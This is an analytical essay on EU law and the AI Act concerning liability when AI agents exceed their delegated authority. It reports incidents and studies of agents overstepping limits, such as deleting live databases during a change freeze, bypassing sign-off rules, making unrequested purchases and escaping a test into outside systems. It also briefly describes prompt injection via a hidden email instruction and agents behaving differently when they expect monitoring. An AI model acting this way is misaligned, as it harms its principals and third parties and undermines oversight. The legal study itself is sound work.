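# Who Is Liable in the EU When an AI Agent Exceeds Its Authority

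## Delegated authority and the ways an AI agent can exceed it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools or other software, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent with the right tools can book a flight, while a chatbot can only reply with text. Companies use agents to write and run code, sort mail and manage files, and consumers use them to shop. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, dates from January 2025 (Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). It used an ordinary web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and could order groceries or book a restaurant table.

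AI agents sometimes do things their users forbade or nobody asked for. In the European Union, who bears any financial loss depends on contract law, payment law, product liability, negligence and some rules of liability without fault. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also sets duties and fines.

Lawyers have long used "agent" for a human who acts for somebody else. Here, "agent" always means the AI system, and such a human is called a "representative". The "principal" is the person or company for whom either acts.

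### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, divides an AI agent into four parts. The model produces the plans and decisions. The harness contains the instructions and guardrails the model runs under, such as a rule that a human must approve expenses above $100. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" slightly more broadly, to mean all the software through which a model receives context, uses tools and affects things outside itself.

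A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, other software carries out the action the text calls for and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask a human. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent does not know what the cap is. It might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. It might also fetch the policy without asking. Most disputes about authority begin with this kind of choice between asking and acting, usually with more at stake.

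An agent's behaviour depends on all four parts together, so a good model can still do damage if its harness is poorly designed or a tool has overly broad permissions. Different companies often supply the parts, which matters when a victim has to decide whom to sue.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, "AI agent" has no legal definition, but the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover agents.

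### The people and companies around it

The model provider supplies the general-purpose model, and the agent builder turns it into an agent by adding tools, instructions and an interface. One company may do both. Anthropic, for example, sells its models to other builders and also sells finished agents. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. The agent builder is therefore usually the provider of the system, even if another company made the model.

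Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that sets an agent to work on its code is therefore both a principal and a deployer, but a consumer who uses an agent for personal shopping is only a principal. The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to her.

None of these parties has complete information about the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a model provider cannot fully foresee the risks that arise once a builder has added particular tools in a particular setting. The builder relies on the provider for information about the model's limits, while the deployer often knows best what the agent does day to day.

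An agent's actions can affect counterparties, who deal with it as a shop does when it accepts an order, and outside victims, who never chose to deal with it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

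After an accident, these parties tend to blame one another. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, published an account of how an agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding product Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane.

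### Authority and technical permission

An AI agent's delegated authority is what its principal has allowed it to do, whether by instruction, by settings or by evident purpose. This often differs from its technical permission, which is what its credentials and tools let it do. An agent exceeds its authority when it acts outside what the principal has allowed, whether or not it has technical permission to do so.

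Evident purpose belongs in the definition because no instruction covers everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human representative whose principal wants a document sent by overnight mail, for at most $100 and with delivery by 10 a.m. The principal did not name a courier, so the representative has to choose one. If one courier charges $95 and another, which has recently been less reliable, charges $75, choosing the more expensive one is probably fine. Spending $150 would break the principal's limit, and the representative would owe the extra $50. The paper works from American law, and national laws in the EU have their own rules on who owes what, but the example is still useful there for understanding how much an instruction allows.

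Kolt draws on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that people with delegated power can use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. For example, a house-sitter with the keys can throw a party without the owner's permission.

In traditional software, the gap between what users can do and what they are authorized to do is narrow, because an administrator assigns each user a role and the system blocks whatever the role does not include. Agents get most of their authority through instructions in ordinary language, and *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much such instructions leave to interpretation. Being able to delete the files in a workspace does not mean an agent is authorized to delete them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in finance, where a research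 agent may be technically able to construct a valid broker order but have no authority to place it. The paper adds that assigning the agent a role in a prompt does not by itself create an enforceable limit. The prompt "You are a research assistant" steers the model's behaviour, but the broker's system will still accept the order.

Settings are harder to classify because they can be evidence of both technical permission and authority. In Claude's apps, a user can mark an action as always allowed, as needing approval, or as blocked. Someone who picks "always allow" for outgoing mail has widened the technical permission, but it is much less clear that she has authorised every email the agent might send. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared permission rules that people wrote in advance with human approval of each action and with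 review by a model. The rules written in advance let through more actions outside the assigned task than either alternative. A company that defends itself with "your settings allowed it" is therefore relying on fairly weak evidence of what the user wanted.

Permission can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. As a task passes from one component to the next, the access can become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what the principal first granted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authority drift", and Kiro's inherited access looks like an example.

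### Five kinds of excess

An agent most plainly exceeds its authority when it breaches an express limit. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues include the incident in their collection. The freeze was clearly stated, but it was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

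An agent can also use its access in a way the task did not call for. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace, and the agent searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file. Nobody had told it not to, but the search went beyond the purpose of the request. An excess of this kind is easier to dispute afterwards than a breach of a written ban.

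An agent can also exceed its authority by taking on a different kind of task. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Moving from advice to action seems to be common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) quotes a user who had wanted the agent to stay in an "advisory role" and found that it had changed the document itself. The paper counts 52 such failures, in which an agent left its role, and 498 in which it went beyond the intended scope of its task. In another 276, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking.

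A third party can cause an agent to exceed its authority by hiding instructions in material the agent will process, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the agent forwards them, it exceeds its authority because the attacker had no authority to give it.

The last kind of excess arises in tests. A developer sets an agent to attack a simulated company network, and the agent gains access to a real company's machines. The developer delegated authority only for acts within the test, so the agent exceeded it, however well the intrusion served the developer's goal.

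These categories describe facts, and no statute lists them. They also overlap. For example, the Replit agent broke an express limit and also used access that its task did not require. The categories still matter legally because they affect what a claimant can prove and whom she can blame.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Wang and colleagues found that an agent exceeded the authority its user had delegated in 261 of 695 documented incidents, but they drew on public databases, which contain only the incidents people report. Their category is also broad enough to include an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

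Zhang and colleagues ran 286 tasks with four models in different configurations, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. They built the tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, put pressure on the agent in each task, and deliberately left the forbidden action available. The rate may well be lower in everyday use, so the result doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised.

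Two of the study's comparisons are more useful for questions of liability. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so many real disputes will involve no hacker and therefore one fewer possible defendant. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, although the study does not establish that consulting the user caused the difference.

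Clear instructions seem to help considerably. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to touch. It exceeded its scope 17.1% of the time without the statement and never with it. Qu and colleagues see this partly as a flaw in benchmarks that state the limits, because the agent can match the text instead of working out the boundary itself, but the reason matters little to a user who wants her files left alone.

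### Three legal questions

People say that a company is "liable" for what its agent did and may mean any of three things.

1. Did someone break a regulatory duty? A public authority asks this, and the usual consequence is an order or a fine.
2. Does the agent's contract bind the principal? This is a dispute between the principal and the counterparty. It may turn on apparent authority, meaning authority that the principal's conduct led the other side reasonably to assume.
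3. Who compensates the harm? Here a victim claims money from whoever the law makes responsible.

An AI agent's actions can lead to a regulatory fine, a binding contract or a duty to pay damages, and one can arise without the others. A fine goes to the state, and the victim may receive none of it. A contract can bind a principal even if nobody broke any rule, and a company that meets its regulatory duties can still owe damages.

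The AI Act addresses only the first question. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirm this. Recital 9, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, leaves existing rights and remedies "unaffected and fully applicable", including compensation under the EU's product liability rules. *Recital 170*, in the European Commission's edition, states that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. The Act also adds a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Whether the existing remedies are effective for victims of AI agents is disputed.

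No one can sue an AI agent, because it has no legal personality. It owns nothing and cannot be a party to a case. Under the EU AI Act, only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies can be providers or deployers. American law currently takes a similar position. Kolt cites the leading American restatement of agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though he also lists scholars who disagree.

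In the courier example, the human representative who spent $150 owed his principal the extra $50. Riedl and Desai note that software faces no such penalty. If an AI agent had overspent instead, the principal would be without the most obvious debtor, and the $50 would have to be borne by the principal, the counterparty or one of the companies behind the agent.

### Four cases

The following cases are invented, and they serve as the test for each body of law.

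1. **Purchase.** A consumer tells a shopping agent to buy a phone and to spend no more than €500. The agent orders one from an online shop for €780.
2. **Deletion.** A company uses a coding agent on its software and tells it to leave live systems alone. The agent deletes a live database. A business customer of the company loses €200,000 in revenue. A consumer who kept family photos there loses them, and restoring them costs €3,000.
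3. **Applicants.** A company asks its office agent to tidy an inbox. The agent starts rejecting job applicants who have written to that address.
4. **Break-in.** A developer tests an agent before release. The agent leaves the test and enters the systems of an outside firm, which has to spend €400,000 on repairs.

The first three cases closely resemble documented incidents. The phone case is like the egg case but with a more expensive purchase, and the database case is similar to the Replit and PocketOS incidents. The photo case resembles an incident that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder with some fifteen years of family pictures. The inbox case resembles the opening example in Zhang and colleagues' paper, in which a user asks only for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete and finds that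 the agent has already started archiving or deleting them.

The four cases differ most in how closely the person harmed was connected to the agent. The phone buyer chose it. The two customers in the deletion case dealt with the company that used the agent, but not with its developer. The applicants only sent an email, and the outside firm had no dealings with the developer. The losses also differ in that the revenue, photos and repair bill each have a monetary figure, while the lost chance of a job does not. None of the cases involves an attacker, though an attacker's hidden instructions could have caused the same events.

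## How the AI Act classifies an agent that leaves its intended purpose

The AI Act sorts AI systems into classes that determine a company's duties. The strictest class short of prohibition is "high-risk", and a system usually falls into it because of its intended purpose, the use for which the provider made it. The provider sets the intended purpose, while the principal sets the agent's delegated authority, so an agent can exceed one without exceeding the other. The agent that paid €780 for a phone exceeded its authority, but its provider built it to buy phones. If a company orders its office agent to score CVs, which the provider's terms prohibit, the agent stays within its authority but leaves its intended purpose.

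In the applicants case, an agent meant only to tidy an inbox sent rejections to job applicants, so it may have exceeded both its authority and its intended purpose. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Did the agent become a high-risk system when it sent the first rejection, and if so, who is its provider?

### The classes and their dates

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its general definitions apply to them. The European Commission explains that a typical agent contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it also has an interface, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) regards the omission as deliberate, because the legislature wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. It adds that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law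 has both the model and the system to regulate.

The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that this does not exclude agents, because the list only gives examples and an agent's actions depend on the model's output anyway.

The classes below come from the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, and the dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

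| Class | What puts an agent in it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of nine banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 (the ninth from 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk, listed use | A purpose on the list in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated product | A role as a safety component of certain regulated products, or as such a product | 2 August 2028 |
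| Transparency duties | Direct interaction with people, or generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | No specific duties |

An agent can have transparency duties and be high-risk at the same time.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives 27 July as the date the law took effect. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems.

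The high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027, so the analysis below covers events from that date. If the agent had rejected the applicants this month, nobody would yet have had those duties.

Some prohibitions don't depend on a system's intended purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that the ban on subliminal manipulation applies as soon as a system can behave that way, even if neither the provider nor the deployer wanted it to. For emotion recognition at work, they think a provider breaks the law only by supplying a system for that purpose, while a deployer breaks it by using any system that way. If they are right, the Act is easier to apply to an agent that goes outside its intended purpose and manipulates people than to one that goes outside it and does recruitment work.

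Transparency duties depend on how the agent deals with people. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Hacker and Holweg read "directly" narrowly. If a booking agent emails a restaurant, the staff read its output but do not interact with the system, so nobody has to tell them that an AI system wrote the email. On this reading, an applicant who gets a rejection by email has no right under that rule to learn that an AI system sent it.

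The general-purpose model is subject to separate rules that depend on its capabilities. All providers of such models must meet documentation and copyright duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

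Agent builders rarely come under the AI Act's rules for model providers. Hacker and Holweg explain that adding prompts, tools or orchestration does not significantly change the model itself, so the model's provider keeps the duties under those rules. The model's tier therefore does not determine whether an office agent is a high-risk system.

### Why purpose decides the class

Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first covers safety components and products under existing EU product law, such as machinery, where a third party must assess the product. The second covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, credit and the administration of justice. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people.

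Under both routes, the provider has to know the system's class before selling it, because a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements from the moment of sale. Purpose matters so much because a provider can state what a product is for before it goes on sale, but nobody can yet observe how customers will use it. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

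In May 2026, the European Commission explained how it reads the classification rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding. Consultation on them ran until 23 July, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. In the part on Annex III, the Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under a listed use. A system can fall under one even if it is not in use, and human involvement does not change the area it is intended for.

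The draft mentions agents once in its discussion of complex systems. A builder might divide recruitment among several agents, with one collecting applications, another scoring them and a third writing to the candidates. The Commission would assess them together as one system if their linked actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose". This stops a builder from escaping the rules by splitting up the work, but it does not address an agent that nobody intended for recruitment.

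General-purpose agents are difficult to classify because a builder may sell one for every kind of office work. Under the draft's general principles, the European Commission would treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this approach as effectively a presumption, and notes that many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment and other human resources work.

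Hacker and Holweg reached the opposite conclusion a month before the draft appeared. They argue that a generic agent is not high-risk, because being capable of a use is different from being intended for it. They also cite Article 25(1)(c), which covers cases where someone turns a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into one that is. They argue that this provision would serve no purpose if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

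This argument works against a rule that all general-purpose systems are high-risk, but the draft contains no such rule. A provider can keep its system out of the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses throughout its materials, and Article 25(1)(c) then applies to a customer who ignores the exclusion. The argument from intention is harder to answer. If a builder's advertisements show the agent ranking candidates, it is reasonable to say the builder intends it for recruitment. That reading is much less natural when the builder's materials never mention recruitment, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether the Act covers that case.

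### What foreseeable misuse adds

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". An agent meant to sort mail that starts answering it arguably fits the second part of this definition, because the change came from its interaction with another system, the mail system.

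A provider of a high-risk system must take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account when it manages risk. But according to the draft, such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so it cannot by itself make a system high-risk. For example, if a provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment from its mail agent's intended purpose, the agent is still not high-risk, even if the provider foresees that it will sometimes answer job applicants. The duty to plan for misuse then does not apply.

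Foreseeability does affect classification when a provider presents its product broadly. The draft's presumption applies "in particular" to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An agent that can read and reply to a company's mail can obviously answer job applicants, so the provider of a general office agent would find it hard to argue that recruitment was too remote to mention.

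### How a customer becomes the provider

Class can change after sale. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- under point (a), by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- under point (b), by substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
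- under point (c), by modifying the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Points (a) and (b) apply only to systems that are already high-risk, so only point (c) can matter for an ordinary office agent. Under that point, a company that starts using a general assistant to select employees takes on the provider's duties, which are far heavier than a deployer's. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

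A company can become a provider under the AI Act without any decision by management. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but a company's employee does so anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might become a provider without realising it.

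The new provider needs information that it probably does not have, such as how the system was tested and where it fails. The 2026 amendment lists what the original provider must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The company in the Copilot example would thus become a provider with no right to Microsoft's help.

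Hacker and Holweg also argue that the model provider, which holds the training data, does not owe this cooperation because it is not the provider of the system. They consider it "almost impossible" for the new provider to meet some of its duties, such as those on training data.

### The applicants case

The agent is an AI system, and none of the nine prohibitions covers rejecting job applicants by email. Point 4(a) of Annex III, the high-risk list, covers systems intended for the recruitment or selection of people. Nannini and colleagues place an agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails in that category.

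DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the draft's test for employment tools is whether the system "materially influences" a decision about a person. Tools that only categorise documents, detect duplicates or plan interviews may fall outside the high-risk class, and so may an agent that only tidies an inbox. DLA Piper adds that a tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, provided that its output heavily influences which candidates advance. Here the agent rejected the candidates with no human involved, so it would plainly be high-risk if its provider had intended that use.

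The agent's classification depends on how its builder presented it. If the builder sold it as an assistant for "all your office work" and excluded nothing, the draft guidelines would treat it as a high-risk system from the day it went on sale. The builder would be its provider and the company its deployer, whether or not anyone later changed its purpose. On Hacker and Holweg's view, the agent was not high-risk at sale, so the case would depend on whether someone changed its purpose under Article 25(1)(c).

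Now suppose that the builder sold a tool for sorting and archiving mail, and excluded recruitment in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Both readings then agree that the agent was not high-risk at sale. If a manager had told it to reject every applicant without a degree, the company would have become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). But she only asked for a tidy inbox. This produces the following difficulty:

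1. Only a person or company can modify an intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c).
2. In the applicants case, no person or company turned the agent to recruitment. The agent did so while carrying out another task.
3. Therefore, either the company's open-ended instruction counts as the modification, or nobody has become the provider of a high-risk system.

If the second alternative is right, the agent builder remains the provider of an AI system that is not high-risk. The agent selects applicants, but nobody has the duties that the Act sets for AI used in recruitment.

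The first premise is hard to deny. Article 25 applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an AI agent cannot be any of these because it lacks legal personality. It is less clear how a deployer could "modify" the intended purpose. If that purpose is whatever the provider's materials state, a deployer cannot modify it, because only the provider can rewrite those materials. Hacker and Holweg reject this literal reading and argue that the deployer's own purpose becomes the benchmark. Otherwise, a company could redirect an ordinary system to a high-risk use without coming under the high-risk rules. This seems right, but it doesn't weaken the premise, because the deployer must still have a purpose that replaces the provider's.

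The second premise is weaker. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", so in a sense everything the agent did in the inbox was the company's use of it. The company chose the mailbox and let the agent send mail. If it had connected the agent to its jobs address and told it to "deal with" whatever came in, the company could hardly deny having chosen to use the agent for recruitment, because dealing with applications includes answering them.

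An instruction to "tidy the inbox" is further from a change of purpose than the Copilot example, in which the employee wanted CVs screened. DLA Piper reads the draft as placing the burden on "the entity determining and directing that use". The company determined that the agent would work in the inbox, but it did not direct it to select applicants. If every open-ended instruction counted as a change of purpose, a company would become the provider for any use its agent took up, and would find out only afterwards.

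The conclusion also does not account for the passage of time. If the manager finds the rejections in the sent folder after a week and lets the agent carry on, the company is from then on knowingly using it to select applicants, and Article 25(1)(c) clearly applies. Only the week before she found them remains in question. That period would be shorter if the company were held to what it ought to have noticed, but Article 25(1)(c) contains no such test.

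On the best reading of the present text, the builder of a broadly advertised agent is probably the high-risk provider, if the Commission's presumption survives. If the builder clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, the company using the agent becomes the provider once it knows what the agent is doing and keeps using it. Until then, the agent has no high-risk provider, so the Act gives the least protection to the applicants who were rejected first. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with practical cases, which could change this answer.

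The other three cases are easier to classify. Annex III does not list buying a phone or ordinary coding, so an agent does not become high-risk by exceeding a price limit or deleting a database. The break-in happened before release, so an exemption for research and testing may apply.

### Whether drift is a substantial modification

An agent might also come under the stricter rules if its behaviour drifts as it builds up memory, receives feedback or connects to new tools. If such drift counted as a "substantial modification", the rules could apply because the system had changed, regardless of what anyone intended.

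Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after it goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which it was assessed. The definition does not require a human to make the change, so an agent's change to itself could in principle qualify.

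This does not solve the applicants case, because an ordinary mail agent never went through a conformity assessment, so there is no earlier assessment to measure the change against. It also isn't clear that the agent changed. The same model, with the same tools and permissions, may simply have received a kind of email that nobody had tested it on.

Drift matters more for an agent that was high-risk from the start. For example, a recruitment agent might remember which candidates managers preferred and gradually give more weight to a certain university. If the provider planned for and assessed this kind of learning, the change is not a substantial modification under the Act. It is one if the provider did not do so and the agent no longer meets the Act's requirements. The company using the agent does not automatically become its provider, however, because Article 25(1)(b) requires that somebody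 "make" the modification. If the agent drifted by itself, the original provider most plausibly remains responsible.

A provider can make this distinction only if it can trace what changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. On that view, such agents could not lawfully be placed on the market, but the conclusion does not cover an agent that was never high-risk.

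### How well the Act fits agents

Hacker and Holweg are the most confident in the framework. They think that agents mostly pose the same kinds of risk as other AI systems, that the Act already gives a clear mandate to regulate them, and that amendments can fill the gaps. Their account works well when a human redirects an agent. They also mention agents that take up a new purpose by themselves, but they discuss this as a problem for the rules on training data, since the data may no longer suit the new task, and do not ask who becomes the provider.

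Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is more basic, because the Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundary can be drawn at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility follows clear roles among human actors. They call these assumptions "brittle" for agents. The applicants case especially supports their criticism of the assumption about roles, since the agent can end up doing recruitment even when every company keeps to its role. They still welcome the draft guidelines for clarifying when a general-purpose system is high-risk. Before the draft, it was unclear whether authorities could look past a provider's stated purpose to how people actually used an agent.

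Nannini and colleagues see the main difficulty as practical. They hold that the laws that apply to an agent depend on what it does, in which field and to whom, and they advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. This fits awkwardly with a high-risk test based on stated purpose, but it is still sound advice for a builder. The inventory for the mail agent would have shown that it could send messages to strangers, including job applicants. The builder could then have blocked outgoing mail or required a human to approve each message. Either measure would have protected the applicants better than a sentence excluding recruitment.

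## What the AI Act requires, and why a breach does not compensate the victim

The AI Act does not directly require an agent to stay within its authority, but it does require providers of high-risk systems to anticipate what a system may do wrong, and deployers to supervise it. Most coding and shopping agents are not high-risk, so few of these duties apply to them. A company that breaches a duty may face an order or a fine, but the Act gives the victim no claim for damages.

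### Duties for high-risk agents

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the agent before release |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the agent so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs |
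| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor the agent and keep its logs |
| 53 | Model provider | Document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

Articles 53 and 55 apply to the model, whether or not the agent built on it is high-risk. The other duties apply only to high-risk agents, and some of these agents will be exempt for years. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, a system already on the market when those rules begin to apply is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the agent's model would probably count as such a change, though the law doesn't address that case.

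Article 9 is the best place to catch an agent exceeding its authority before it happens. It requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against metrics they defined in advance, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The builder of a recruitment agent could measure how often the agent writes to candidates without approval, and not release it if the rate is above a set limit. But Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an agent spending too much on a phone hardly fits any of these. Tests can also mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected to be monitored, and behaved differently when they didn't.

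Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. For a recruitment agent, it does not prescribe what each entry must contain. A log might therefore show that the agent sent a rejection at 9:14 but not what the company had told it to do, and a dispute about delegated authority usually depends on those instructions. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but many agents run on the builder's servers, so the deployer may not control their logs. Providers have a similar duty for the logs they control.

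Article 14 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and avoid relying on it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so an agent that acts alone for hours needs more oversight than one that only makes suggestions.

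The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, starting with following the "instructions for use". These are the provider's instructions to the company, such as a warning not to connect the agent to a live mailbox, and not the company's instructions to the agent. A company can therefore comply fully with Article 26 even if its agent disobeys it, or breach the article even if the agent obeys every command.

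A deployer must also give the people supervising the system the necessary training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately. An employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and a deployer of a recruitment system must tell applicants that they are subject to it.

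Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk agent and the company that supplies its model to set out in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine.

Article 55 covers the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice spells out the duties it imposes. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires providers to test these models in realistic conditions, including as agents that use tools over many steps. Providers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A single deleted database would not normally count as a "systemic" risk, which requires a significant effect on the EU market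 or society. A flaw that led thousands of agents on the same model to delete databases might well qualify.

### Where the duties fit agents badly

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a supervisor to read the command, understand it and press a stop button. The power to reverse an output also helps little when the output is a sent email or the deletion of a database with no backup. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without humans.

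This objection is strong if oversight means watching an agent work, but Article 14 also allows a provider to build safeguards into the system. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls, where appropriate, for operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A database account without permission to delete is one such constraint, and it works even if no human is fast enough to intervene and the model ignores its prompt. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's privileges to be placed outside the generative model.

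A company could keep much of an agent's usefulness by restricting only the actions that are hard to undo. Hacker and Holweg propose a contractual "traffic light" system in which authorisation for a task depends on its operational risk. An office agent might archive mail freely, ask before sending a reply and have no access to the jobs address. This design would be a sensible way for the provider of a high-risk agent to meet Article 14, though the Act does not require it.

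Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the "accuracy" required by Article 15 presupposes a correct answer, which many agent tasks do not have. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A single accuracy score would not have shown both what the agent did well and where it failed.

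It is easier to measure whether an agent exceeded its authority than whether it performed well, because questions such as whether it paid more than €500 or wrote to somebody outside the company have definite answers. A provider could test for such breaches and publish how often they occur, as researchers already do. But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves providers considerable freedom to measure something else. Its cybersecurity duty fits prompt injection better, because it covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's use or output.

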